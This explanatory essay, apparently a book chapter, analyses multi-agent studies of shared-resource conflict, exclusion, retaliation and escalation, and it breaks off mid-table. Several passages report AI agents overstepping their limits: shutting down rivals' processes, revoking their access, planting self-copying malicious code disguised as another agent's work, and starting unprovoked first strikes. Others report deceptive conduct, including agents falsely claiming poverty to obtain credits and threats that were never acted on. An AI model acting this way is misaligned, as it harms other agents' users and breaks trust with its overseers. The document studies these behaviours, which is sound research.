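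Accurate information about demand can cause crowding. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two, so the group could have finished in two rounds. When GPT-6 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A first. The ten that A rejected then all moved to B, which had been idle. The eight still left all went back to A, and the work took four rounds. Agents that could not see the request counts mostly kept trying A and finished sooner.

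In a later test, server A had recovered from a failure, but the status report still listed it as down. Nine agents had one round left. When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents were given both an explanation of how A could recover and a record of a successful request there, all nine chose A in all 24 trials. A processed six jobs and server B none, although together they could have processed eight. The record still helped, because without it fewer agents tried A and more missed their deadlines. But each agent had a two-thirds chance of success at A, while any one agent that switched to B would have been certain to succeed. Unlike flooding the queue, crowding onto A was self-defeating for the individual agent, and the agents did it anyway because they had the same information and reasoned alike.

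Ezaki and colleagues reduced the crowding without telling the agents to cooperate, by giving each agent a number and no instructions for using it. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers spread out over the two servers and completed more jobs than groups whose members all had the same number. The overall popularity of each server barely changed.

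## Driving rivals away from a shared resource

An agent that uses a shared resource sparingly usually leaves more for its rivals to take. If it can keep them away, what it leaves will still be there later, so it has a reason to conserve. Aggression can also protect a resource simply by reducing the number of agents using it at once. Both effects count against the argument that aggression undermines itself, and both appeared in a 2017 experiment with learning agents.

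### Apples that grow only near other apples

Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained agents in a game much like Gathering, except that these agents could destroy the supply of apples. The chance that a picked apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
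|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Thinning a dense patch to two apples slows regrowth at least fivefold and often tenfold. If an agent takes the last apple, none grow back in that patch until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

An agent could tag a rival with a beam, which removed the rival for 25 steps. As in Gathering, tagging earned no reward directly. The agents could not negotiate, and each learned only from its own harvest.

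The agents could learn restraint. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without destroying the supply, because it benefited from every apple it left to grow.

### Collapse and recovery

Groups of agents went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity. At first the agents moved at random and picked whatever apples they came across. They found no benefit in tagging each other and soon almost stopped tagging. Apples stayed plentiful, and the total harvest was close to its peak.

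By about episode 900, the agents had become so good at finding dense patches that they stripped them faster than the apples could grow back. At the worst point, the apples ran out about halfway through each episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as they had when they moved at random.

The harvest began to recover around episode 1500, when agents learned to tag rivals while apples were scarce and take the apples those rivals would have taken. With more training, they also did this when apples were more abundant. As agents spent more time tagged out of the game, the harvest rose slightly above its original level, and the apples lasted until the end of the episode.

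Tagging helped because it reduced the number of agents harvesting at once, an effect that doesn't require any agent to aim at conservation. Suppose rivals tag each agent once for every 75 steps it plays, and each tag removes it for 25 steps. Each agent is then absent a quarter of the time, so twelve agents put only as much pressure on the apples as nine would.

Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam. Those agents ended up harvesting much less sustainably and often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. This comparison is stronger evidence than the timing alone, which is weak because the agents were still learning other skills when the harvest recovered. Tagging here increased the number of apples available, whereas in Gathering it mainly changes who gets them.

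### Why every agent ends up tagging

Perolat and colleagues tested whether an agent would do better to stop tagging by simulating groups that mixed agents trained to tag with agents that never tagged. They plotted the average harvest of each type against the number of non-taggers, in what is called a Schelling diagram. After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers harvested more than non-taggers in every mix, so tagging was the dominant choice and the only equilibrium was for everyone to tag. Yet the group's average harvest was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers.

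These invented harvests follow the same pattern:

| Non-taggers | Each tagger | Each non-tagger | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 21 | 14 | 20.4 |
| 6 | 27 | 21 | 24 |
| 7 | 32 | 20 | 25 |
| 8 | 34 | 18 | 23.3 |

In the best mix, a non-tagger earns 20. If it starts to tag, it earns 27 and six non-taggers remain. Each of them has a similar incentive to switch, including the last, which would raise its harvest from 14 to 20. Eventually all twelve tag and earn 20 each.

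Tagging is therefore self-defeating for the group but not for the individual agent. If the agents took turns so that only five tagged in any episode, each would average 25 instead of 20. But a group in which nobody tags might do worse than one in which everyone tags, since the apples often ran out early when no agent could tag.

The graph also compares only two learned ways of playing. If all twelve agents had harvested as carefully as the lone agent, they might have had no use for tagging.

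Early in training, tagging also helped bystanders. After 500 episodes, each additional tagger raised the harvests of the other agents, whether or not they tagged. This is the opposite of what happens in the example where agents run scripts that pause one another's jobs. After 3,000 episodes, the effect was mixed. When more than five agents already did not tag, another agent that stopped tagging helped the remaining taggers but hurt the other non-taggers (see the last three rows of the table).

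### Territory and inequality

In another run, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them out of it and collected more apples than they did. It kept a healthy stock of apples in its territory, while the other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map.

Once rivals could no longer take the apples the tagger left, it was in much the same position as the lone agent that had learned restraint. But its success did little for the others. If each of the twelve agents worked for a different person, eleven of them would have had an agent shut out of the best-kept part of the map.

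Perolat and colleagues then gave all the agents the beam and built maps with walled regions. Harvests became more unequal where each region had a single entrance, because one agent could defend it. The first agent to learn how to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time. Its lead eventually disappeared if the regions were equally rich, but the other agents never caught up if one region was richer. Early learners had no such advantage on maps with extra entrances or no walls, although the agents had the same abilities and the same beam on every map.

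Later experiments suggest that aggression protects apples reliably only where agents can hold territory. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps in three versions of the apple game (*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, 2021). Apples grew back more slowly than in the 2017 game, with at most a 2.5 per cent chance per step. The table shows the average harvest per agent, with ranges across three learning algorithms.

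| Map | Agents rewarded for their own harvest | Agents rewarded for the group's harvest | Agents moving at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 16 | 51–66 | 30 |
| Rooms that one agent can defend | 51–99 | 17–28 | 0.3 |
| Rooms that take two agents to defend | 19–21 | 20–45 | 0.2 |

In the open field, self-interested agents collected about half as much as agents that moved at random. They could tag one another, but their harvest did not recover as it had in 2017, perhaps because the apples regrew more slowly or because the group was larger, with sixteen agents. In rooms that one agent could defend, agents using the same algorithms collected three to six times as much as in the open. Most of that advantage disappeared when a room had two entrances, because an agent then had to rely on a partner to guard one entrance and to leave some apples unpicked.

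Agents rewarded for the group's harvest showed the opposite pattern and did best in the open field. They had no selfish reason to guard a room. But sharing rewards makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its actions helped, so poor learning may partly explain their low harvests indoors.

### Keeping out the wrong agents

In the apple game, it hardly matters which agents are absent as long as enough are. Exclusion can also protect a shared good by keeping out the agents most likely to exploit it. *Hostility prevents the tragedy of the commons in metapopulation with asymmetric migration* (Bairagya and Chakraborty, 2026) models this in a queenless ant species. Small ants do the colony's work. Larger ants reproduce without working, and in an isolated colony they spread until it collapses. They also move between colonies more often, and colonies kill many of the immigrants they detect.

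In the model, a colony kills the same share h of immigrants of both types. Let μ_C be the rate at which workers migrate and μ_D the rate at which cheats do. If two colonies are alike, arrivals replace departures except for the ants killed on arrival, so migration reduces the workers' growth rate by hμ_C and the cheats' by hμ_D. In a colony of almost nothing but cheats, a worker's own growth rate is lower than a cheat's by an amount s. Workers can therefore spread there only if

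h(μ_D − μ_C) > s

If cheats migrate at a rate of 0.3, workers migrate at 0.1, and s is 0.1, workers can spread when rare only if colonies kill more than half of all immigrants. If colonies kill none, rare workers cannot spread however often cheats migrate.

Hostility to all newcomers can work against cheats without anyone having to identify them, because cheats migrate more often than workers and so more of them die. If workers migrated more often, the same hostility would hurt them more. Likewise, a network that is hostile to all new AI agents would protect its resources only if exploitative agents moved around more than cooperative ones.

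### When fighting destroys the resource

Driving agents away cannot help if using the resource does not deplete it, and it does harm if the fighting causes damage. Both conditions hold in Territory: Rooms, another Melting Pot world. Nine agents start in separate rooms whose walls are made of the resource they want. An agent claims a piece of wall by touching it or firing a claiming beam at it. Once a claim has lasted 100 steps, the piece has a 1 per cent chance of yielding a reward in each step until the claim ends. Agents can also fire a weapon beam. Two hits permanently destroy a piece of wall, and hitting an agent removes it for the rest of the 1,000-step episode and cancels its claims.

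Suppose each reward is worth 1. At step 500, an agent destroys two of its own pieces to break into the next room, removes the neighbour and claims 20 pieces there. The claimed pieces start producing rewards at step 600 and produce about 80 by the end. The two destroyed pieces would have earned the attacker 10, so it gains 70. The neighbour loses the 100 it would have earned in the second half, so together the two agents are 30 worse off.

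The attack looks profitable only if other agents don't respond. While the attacker is next door, its own room is undefended, and Leibo and colleagues point out that it then becomes rational for another neighbour to invade. That neighbour then leaves its own room open, and the fighting can spread while the walls disappear.

Aggression seems to have backfired for some agents. Agents trained with the A3C algorithm scored an average of 236 each when they played together, while those trained with V-MPO averaged 54. V-MPO agents averaged 233 when they were trained on shared rewards instead of their own. Fighting is the most likely explanation for the gap, although the scores do not measure fighting.

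Agents that had not trained with aggressive neighbours did badly among them. A single A3C agent among eight aggressive ones earned an average of 27, while agents trained specifically for that situation averaged 273, more than A3C agents earned among themselves. An agent that stays out of the fighting can benefit most from it. According to Leibo and colleagues, a newcomer among aggressive neighbours often does best to wait until they have fought and then claim the areas they have left empty.

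Melting Pot also includes a test that fills every player slot with copies of one agent, to show what would happen if everyone behaved as that agent does. The test is meant to expose overly aggressive agents, which may do well among peaceful agents but badly among copies of themselves. A developer about to release thousands of copies of one agent would have good reason to run this test.

### A war game with a shared biosphere

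Language model agents have also preserved more of a shared resource while attacking one another more, but it is much less clear that the attacks were the cause. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) ran a war game with 20 GPT-5 Mini agents. The agents shared a stock called the biosphere, which could shrink but never grow. If it ran out within 40 turns, the game ended and everyone lost.

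Each agent began with 5 blocks of polluting industry, 10 of green industry and 5 of military force. Every turn, each polluting block used up 1 unit of the biosphere, as did each military block an agent had beyond its number of green blocks. If nobody changed their holdings, the 20 agents would use 100 units a turn, or 4,000 in a full game. The biosphere started with between 1,000 and 10,000 units.

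An agent could attack one neighbour per turn, and won if it had more military blocks. Both sides then lost as many military blocks as the victim had. The attacker could take one industrial block for each military block it had left, starting with the polluting ones. An agent with no industry left was out of the game.

Such attacks can slow the damage. Suppose both sides have 5 polluting and 6 green blocks, and an attacker with 9 military blocks defeats a victim with 7. Before the fight, they use up 8 + 6 = 14 units a turn. The fight destroys 14 military blocks, leaving the attacker with 2 and the victim with none, and the attacker takes 2 of the victim's polluting blocks. They now use up 7 + 3 = 10 units a turn. The saving comes entirely from the destroyed military blocks, because the stolen blocks pollute as much as before. An agent could undo the saving by rebuilding its forces.

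#### Visible neighbours

In half of the first 96 runs, the agents could see what their neighbours owned. These runs had almost three times as many attacks as the other half, and 22.6 per cent of the biosphere was left at the end, compared with 3.5 per cent. The average survival rate was 0.55 in both conditions.

This does not show that the attacks preserved the biosphere. Seeing their neighbours' holdings could also have changed what the agents built, which affects the biosphere directly. The causation may also run the other way, because games lasted longer when neighbours were visible, giving the agents more turns to attack.

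Bhandary and colleagues ran each combination of settings only once in this first round. Comparing 48 runs with 48 others is more reliable than comparing any single pair of runs, but it cannot establish how the effect depended on the other settings.

The agents' instructions also included the false claim that green industry could restore the biosphere, when it could only reduce further losses. An agent might therefore have built green industry to repair damage that was permanent, or polluted more because it expected to repair the damage later.

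What the agents believed about the stock affected how they behaved. In a later test that started with 10,000 units, telling agents how much was left reduced the share they preserved from 73 to 57 per cent, perhaps because they could see there was plenty. With 2,000 units, the same information reduced attacks from 284 to 223 a run, but the biosphere still ran out every time.

Another result suggests that the attacks were not the main cause. When agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been, the share of the biosphere they preserved rose from 40 to 54 per cent, although the number of attacks barely changed. An experiment that gave agents this information but allowed no attacks would test this more directly, as the run without a beam did in the apple game.

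#### Declared intentions

In a second round of runs, all with visible neighbours, some agents could also announce whether they would attack next turn, and whom. Extinction fell from 40 per cent of runs to 7 per cent. These percentages match 6 of 15 runs and 4 of 60, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Yet attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 a run, and even without permission to lie, agents departed from their announcements 44 per cent of the time.

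Individual survival fell from 0.65 to 0.35, so the group seems to have lasted longer by losing many of its members. Bhandary and colleagues conclude that announcements organised the conflict without reducing it, leaving a smaller group of survivors with more of the biosphere.

But the loss may be smaller than it looks. Only 60 per cent of the runs without announcements avoided extinction, so the survival rate of 0.65 must include some agents that were still playing when the biosphere ran out. If those agents count as lost, survival was between 25 and 60 per cent without announcements and between 28 and 35 per cent with them, so announcements may have eliminated many agents or almost none.

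### Exile by vote

Agents can also exclude one another by passing rules. Rehm let groups of five agents in a GovSim fishery propose laws, written as short computer programs, and pass them by majority vote. The laws could limit catches, move savings between agents or remove a member permanently. Before each vote, software tested the law on a copy of the game and showed the voters what it would change.

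Exile under such a law can be a form of aggression. If the other agents vote to remove one that has broken no rule, only because the resource can't support them all, they benefit just as they would if they had driven it away. The vote changes who decides, and perhaps how fairly, but the removed agent still loses access to the resource.

The table shows how often a group lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving. Exiled agents do not count as starving.

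| Lake's final capacity | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.5% | 75% |
| 65 | 5% | 5% |
| 56 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when there was enough for everyone, although even that difference could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. They made almost no difference in the poorest lake.

Across the three lakes, 17 per cent of the agents' proposals would have immediately exiled at least one agent, and the preview named those who would be removed. Only 1.6 per cent of these proposals passed. In the poorest lake, removing one agent early would have been enough, but 91 of the 118 proposals whose preview named victims would have removed at least two, often including the proposer. Only one of the 91 passed.

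Agents were much more willing to approve an exile that would happen later. Rehm asked agents to vote on different versions of a law from one of the runs. When the preview named an agent to be removed immediately, 8 per cent of votes were in favour, compared with 55 per cent when the removal was to happen in a later round. Most voters understood the law, since two thirds of those who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons. Hiding the name had less effect than delaying the removal, as 15 per cent of votes favoured immediately removing one unnamed agent.

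The agents objected to exile more on procedural grounds than because of the harm it would cause. Telling voters that the exiled agent would not survive lowered support for removing another agent by 10 percentage points. Telling them that exile required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning lowered it by 28 points, because the proposed law met none of these conditions.

The agents' willingness to leave also depended heavily on their instructions. In the most severe shortage, agents voted for their own removal 34 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, while adding one about self-interest cut it to 2.5 per cent. A developer could therefore make an agent the first to give way, or almost impossible to remove, without changing the model.

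### Force and rules

An agent can tag a rival without anyone's consent, so tagging can begin as soon as one agent finds it profitable. In the apple game, it became common when apples were scarce and the need to reduce harvesting was greatest. Removing a member by vote requires agreement, which can come too late. In Rehm's runs, all seven groups that first removed a member in the opening rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until round six or later. These numbers are small, and groups able to agree early may already have been doing better.

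Letting one agent enact laws alone removed the delay, but in the poorest lake these groups avoided starvation in only 15 per cent of runs. Groups that still voted but reasoned at greater length avoided it in 27.5 per cent. All of those successes involved removing members, and the groups seem to have shrunk more than they needed to. Runs with longer reasoning that reached the twelfth round ended with about two agents on average, though the lake could feed four.

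Force also uses up effort that agents could spend on the resource. *Normative Feeling* (2024) describes a simulation in which agents punished one another by taking energy. In some runs, this kept the population from growing too fast and then collapsing, but it harmed agents so much that the population stayed very small. An observer who measured only the resource would count those runs as successes.

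Force and rules also differ in which agents go without the resource. Force favours agents that are quick, well placed or first to learn, as on the maps with single entrances. A rule can have agents take turns going without, but only if they can survive a turn. In the apple game they can, because an agent loses only the apples it misses during its 25 steps away. In the fishery, an agent that could not cover its needs for a single round was permanently eliminated, so sharing the shortage equally could have starved everyone.

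Groups also had remedies other than exclusion. When Rehm gave groups in the poorest lake a common reserve of 100 units at the start, they avoided starvation in 11 of 40 runs, and all five agents survived in 10 of those. The agents still had to pass a law to share out the reserve, but they hardly ever proposed exile. Where a lake can feed everyone, a catch limit can protect it without removing anybody. Agents approved 35 per cent of proposed catch limits, a far higher share than for proposed exiles.

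These rules worked without force partly because the game's software carried them out, so an agent that lost its place could not keep fishing. On a network without such software, an exiled agent might ignore the vote and keep using the resource, and the others would have to drive it away.

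## Retaliation and escalation among language model agents

An agent that others lock out or vote into exile may fight back. In repeated games, retaliation deters aggression if the aggressor cares enough about later rounds. But it can also lead each side to answer the other's hostile acts with stronger ones, and in such an escalation an agent that never meant to attack anyone can lose as much as one that did.

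### How an escalation starts

Suppose the accounts agent needs an old version of a database program and the research agent needs the new one. The server can hold only one version, and neither agent knows about the other. A conflict can then develop in four steps:

1. The accounts agent installs the old version, which removes the new one. The research agent finds its program gone and reinstalls it, which removes the old one.
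2. After a few rounds of this, each agent concludes that someone is undoing its work on purpose.
3. The research agent blocks all changes to the program, meaning only to protect its work.
4. The accounts agent finds the block, takes it for an attack and starts shutting down the research agent's processes.

The research agent had no real opponent at the start, but now it has one. Anything it does in reply will in turn confirm the accounts agent's suspicion.

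The mistake in the second step comes from considering too few explanations. Suppose the research agent initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that someone is hostile and an 80 per cent chance of a technical fault. A hostile agent would remove the program again with probability 0.9, and a fault with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, one more removal raises the chance of hostility to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69 per cent. A second raises it to 95 per cent.

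The agent could also have initially assigned a 20 per cent chance that the program was being removed by a colleague with incompatible orders, who would remove it as often as an enemy would. After two removals, it would then consider an enemy and a colleague equally likely, at about 49 per cent each, and would have good reason to ask before retaliating.

Misreading can also turn mild responses into escalation. Suppose each agent means to answer with 80 per cent of the harm it thinks the other did, but overestimates that harm by half. Each response is then 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as strong as the act before it, and the tenth is about six times as strong as the original act. If both agents judged the harm correctly, the tenth response would be about a tenth as strong as the original act. Even then, retaliation would continue while the agents' orders conflict. If their ordinary work adds 1 unit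 of new harm each turn, the total harm per turn levels off at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 units.

Language models can sometimes foresee that an aggressive move may provoke retaliation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) quotes a Llama 4 Scout agent in a repeated game that tempts players to undercut each other. The agent reasoned that its partner might see a lower bid as exploitation and retaliate, "potentially starting a downward spiral".

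An escalation can end when one agent disables the others so that they cannot retaliate, or when all but one give up. The agents may also agree on a truce, which usually requires them to realise that the others are following orders too. A truce alone leaves those orders in conflict, so at least one agent must leave its own unfulfilled. Alternatively, a person may intervene, restore lost access and change the orders.

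### Three agents and one codebase

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with conflicting orders, which it had designed after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Each run had three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. All three were told to rewrite a Python program on a fourth machine, each in a different language. None started with any information about the others. The researchers observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model.

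Agents on every model took the others to be hostile and began to sabotage them while protecting their own work. They shut down one another's programs, revoked one another's access and planted malicious code that copied itself. They disguised some of this code as another agent's work. With three agents, this can widen a conflict, because the victim may retaliate against the wrong agent.

Anthropic classified a run as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

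Force sometimes achieved the aggressor's goal. The program could end up in only one language, so an agent that locked out its two rivals could finish its task without further retaliation. A run with no winner was worse for everyone, since all three agents had spent four hours undoing one another's work.

The 98 per cent figure describes only how runs ended, and it includes truces that followed a successful attack. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace. One Mythos Preview agent called revoking its rivals' access "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks do not necessarily coordinate better, and can use force sooner. An agent that makes peace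 after a lock-out may negotiate from a stronger position, since the others depend on it to let them back in.

Truces usually began when an agent recognised that the others had conflicting orders. Agents left apologies in notes attached to the code, removed their malicious programs, explained the problem and asked for a human to decide. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly". Asking a human leaves the choice of language to the users, whereas the performance contests that some Mythos 5 agents held instead gave the losers' users no say.

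All three agents in each run used the same model, and a truce requires all three to agree. If they decided independently, each would have to agree 99.3 per cent of the time for 98 per cent of runs to end in a truce. Copies of one model do not decide independently, so the high rate is probably due in part to their similarity. A single agent using a model that keeps fighting could prevent a truce among peaceful agents, or force them to lock it out.

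Anthropic attributes the behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. This fits the Bayesian example, in which the agent escalates because it never considers that it might have a colleague with different orders. If this explanation is right, telling agents in advance that others may have conflicting orders could prevent many of these fights.

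### How readily models retaliate

Whether an attack starts an escalation depends on the victim as well. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studied how models combine apologies, compensation and later cooperation in a game where each agent could cooperate or defect. Agents whose partner had just exploited them defected next at very different rates:

| Model | Defected after exploitation |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 59 of 60 |
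| Gemini | 39 of 60 |
| Claude | 28 of 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 60 |

An aggressor could exploit GPT-5.5 repeatedly at little risk, while one attack on Mistral would almost certainly bring retaliation. But some of these defections may not have been retaliation. Some agents appealed to trust and mutual benefit when recommending defection, either to persuade the partner or because they had misread the payoffs. So a friendly message after a conflict is weak evidence that the sender will stop defecting.

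In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents running on 15 models were assigned to groups. In one version, another group excluded, blamed and robbed an agent's group for five rounds. The agent then divided ten points between one of the perpetrators and an uninvolved member of the same hostile group. On 14 of the 15 models, the perpetrator received almost no points. The agent gave up nothing by taking this revenge, because it had to give the points away anyway. Still, the result shows that the agents remembered who had attacked them and withheld benefits from them. An aggressor can lose partners this way even if no one attacks it in return.

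In another version, two members of an agent's own group persecuted it while the rest went along. Agents that only watched this happen to a fellow member also came to identify less with the group, though the drop was about half as large as the victim's.

### Striking first

Retaliation cannot deter an attack that ends the game. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had models choose each period between attacking and doing nothing. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Any attack ended the game, so the victim could not respond. Chupilkin tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model on four versions of the game, with 20 games per model in each version.

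| Version | Wars in 80 games | Wars in period one | One attacker | Several attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 52 | 51 | 25 | 27 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 65 | 59 | 14 | 51 |
| Two agents, told there are ten periods | 80 | 60 | 28 | 52 |
| Two agents, with public messages | 34 | 33 | 27 | 7 |

Most of these wars began before either side had done anything, so they did not result from escalation. GPT-5 reasoned that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst outcome, in which only the other side attacks. Leibo and colleagues call this motive fear. Across all four versions, 96 per cent of GPT-5's games and 33 per cent of Sonnet's ended in war.

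Adding a third agent made war more likely, partly because a larger share of agents attacked (62 per cent, up from 49 per cent in the basic version). Sonnet never went to war in the basic version but did so in 30 per cent of its three-agent games. When agents knew the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war, usually at once. Several agents reasoned backward from the last period, as game theory predicts.

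When agents could send messages, games in which both sides attacked fell from 27 to 7, but games in which one side attacked a peaceful partner went from 25 to 27. An agent could read the other's message only in the following period, and almost every war began in period one, before either had read anything. Knowing that they would be able to talk must therefore have restrained them more than anything they said. That knowledge seems to have reduced mutual fear without stopping agents from exploiting peaceful partners.

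The prompt also ranked the outcomes without giving them numerical values. If peace brings benefits in every period, ten peaceful periods may be worth far more than one successful attack, but the agents could not tell from the ranking alone. GPT-5 may have attacked so often partly because it treated the first period as the only one, while Sonnet often wrote about benefits that continued over time.

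### Crime and survival in Emergence World

Agents in longer simulations have time to retaliate, form alliances and recover from attacks. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated town that their company, Emergence AI, built for such simulations. Five copies of the town ran for 15 days, each with ten agents and the same roles, rules and starting resources. Only the models differed. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents could write, trade, do research and vote on laws. They could also steal, punch one another and burn buildings, although the rules forbade all three.

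The crime totals below come from the company's own summary, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | 0, within seven days |

The paper reports the same survivors and also reports no crime in the Claude town, but its breakdown by agent puts the mixed town's violations at 237, not 352. Its own figures also conflict, since its table gives 28 fires for an agent called Flora and an appendix describing the same campaign gives 56. The large differences between towns are therefore more reliable than the exact totals.

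Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and published one representative run of each. They report that the numbers varied between runs but that each town's general outcome stayed the same. Some descriptions of the study mistakenly treat each town as a single run.

#### How the Grok agents died

No agent in the Grok town simulation could die from a punch, although the town looks like a case of violence destroying a society. Agents died only if their energy reached zero or the others voted to remove them. Energy fell constantly, and agents restored it by going home and paying credits. Each agent began with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved grants.

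Violence could still kill indirectly. A thief took all of a victim's credits, up to ten, which could leave the victim unable to pay for energy until it received a grant or a gift. Arson closed a building for four hours, so burning an agent's home could keep the agent from recharging. Retaliation also took up turns that agents could have used to earn credits.

Akkil and colleagues do not give a cause for each Grok death, but they mention that a Grok agent called Mira announced that it was dying and begged for one more credit while holding about 15. Mira had the means to survive but did not recharge. The GPT-5 Mini agents committed almost no crime but died out because, according to Emergence AI, they failed to take the actions they needed to stay alive. The Grok agents may have died of similar neglect, perhaps made worse by theft.

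The Gemini town is further evidence against blaming violence alone. It recorded 683 crimes in 15 days, or about 46 a day, the same rate as Grok's 183 in four days, yet all ten Gemini agents survived. Violations made up a similar share of all actions in both towns, 5.3 per cent for Gemini and 4.6 per cent for Grok. However, Gemini's crimes built up more slowly at first, so its agents may have had time to save some credits before the worst of the crime.

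Aggression in the Gemini town was therefore not self-defeating in terms of survival. The agents may have been worse off in other ways, since they lost credits and the use of buildings.

#### Retaliation in the towns

The Grok agents began to retaliate within hours. On the first evening, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, which punched back within the same minute. About an hour later, Grok's version of Flora threatened Anchor and then stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. Five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day, and similar chains of punches, threats and thefts continued until the town died out.

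The instructions encouraged some of this in every town. They described violence as criminal but also listed punching and intimidating others as ways to gain influence, which agents needed to maintain. The "conflict mediator" had orders to manufacture conflict, including by physical confrontation. These instructions cannot explain why the towns differed, but the same models might behave better in a town that did not reward dominance.

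Kade, an agent that ran on Claude and had committed no violations in the Claude town, eventually retaliated against another agent in the mixed town. Flora, which ran on Gemini, burned down Kade's home twice and burned the shared library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, its only violations in 4,122 actions. This does not seem to have deterred Flora, which set 12 fires on day 12.

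Akkil and colleagues call such changes normative drift, meaning that an agent's behavior shifts toward that of the agents around it. But Kade may just as well have been retaliating, because it attacked only the agent that had attacked it.

Their other main example is that Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of actions in their own town but only 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Peaceful neighbours may have restrained them, but the two figures also cover different roles. The Grok town's figure covers all ten roles, while the mixed town had only three Grok agents, which worked as a scientist, an architect and an intelligence specialist. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent had the role with instructions to destabilise rivals. A fairer comparison would match each Grok agent in the mixed town with the one that had the same role in the Grok town.

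Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations counted in the paper for the mixed town. Crime there rose steeply, then levelled off around the time seven agents died. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but with only three agents left, there were also fewer attackers and victims. The two Claude agents seem to have been among the survivors. That would fit the idea that avoiding fights helps an agent survive, but it could also reflect how well each model managed its energy.

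The Claude town had no violence, but its agents did exploit one another. The researchers checked messages against payment records and confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent begged others for credits while falsely claiming to have none, the most in any town. A developer who counted only punches, thefts and fires would have missed these cases.

### Threats in simulated crises

An agent that threatens force can gain from it without a fight if the other side gives way. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested this in 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a fictional state. Every turn, it assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete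 surrender to full nuclear war.

The state that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points won the game. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces. If both escalated equally, neither gained territory and both lost strength, much as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

#### Whether opponents yielded

Threats seldom made opponents reduce their level of violence. Payne counted 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent. Opponents also de-escalated after only 25 per cent of actions that at least raised the prospect of nuclear weapons, and less often after a state had used them.

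These numbers do not establish Payne's conclusion that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. The 208 cases include opponents that held steady, which is a success for a threat meant to prevent further escalation. To tell whether threats had any effect, we would also need to know how often opponents stepped back without being threatened.

The count also mostly reflects one model, GPT-5.2, which made 241 of the 285 threats. It often failed to act on them, so its opponents learned to discount them. Claude made only 34 threats and acted on them more consistently, yet opponents stepped back about equally often, after 29 per cent of its threats and 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's.

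A threat that succeeds 27 per cent of the time is worth making only if the loss from failure is small compared with the gain from success. Suppose a state gains G if the threat succeeds and loses c if it fails, through either a fight or a loss of credibility. The threat is worthwhile if 0.27G exceeds 0.73c, so c must be less than about 37 per cent of G.

No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing badly. Their mildest action, returning all forces to their original positions, made up 7 per cent of choices. The scoring may partly explain this, because a state that backed down while its opponent kept fighting lost territory. The same models might have made concessions in a game that rewarded compromise.

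#### Restraint and deadlines

Restraint put models at a disadvantage in games without a deadline, but the results were different in games with a deadline. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
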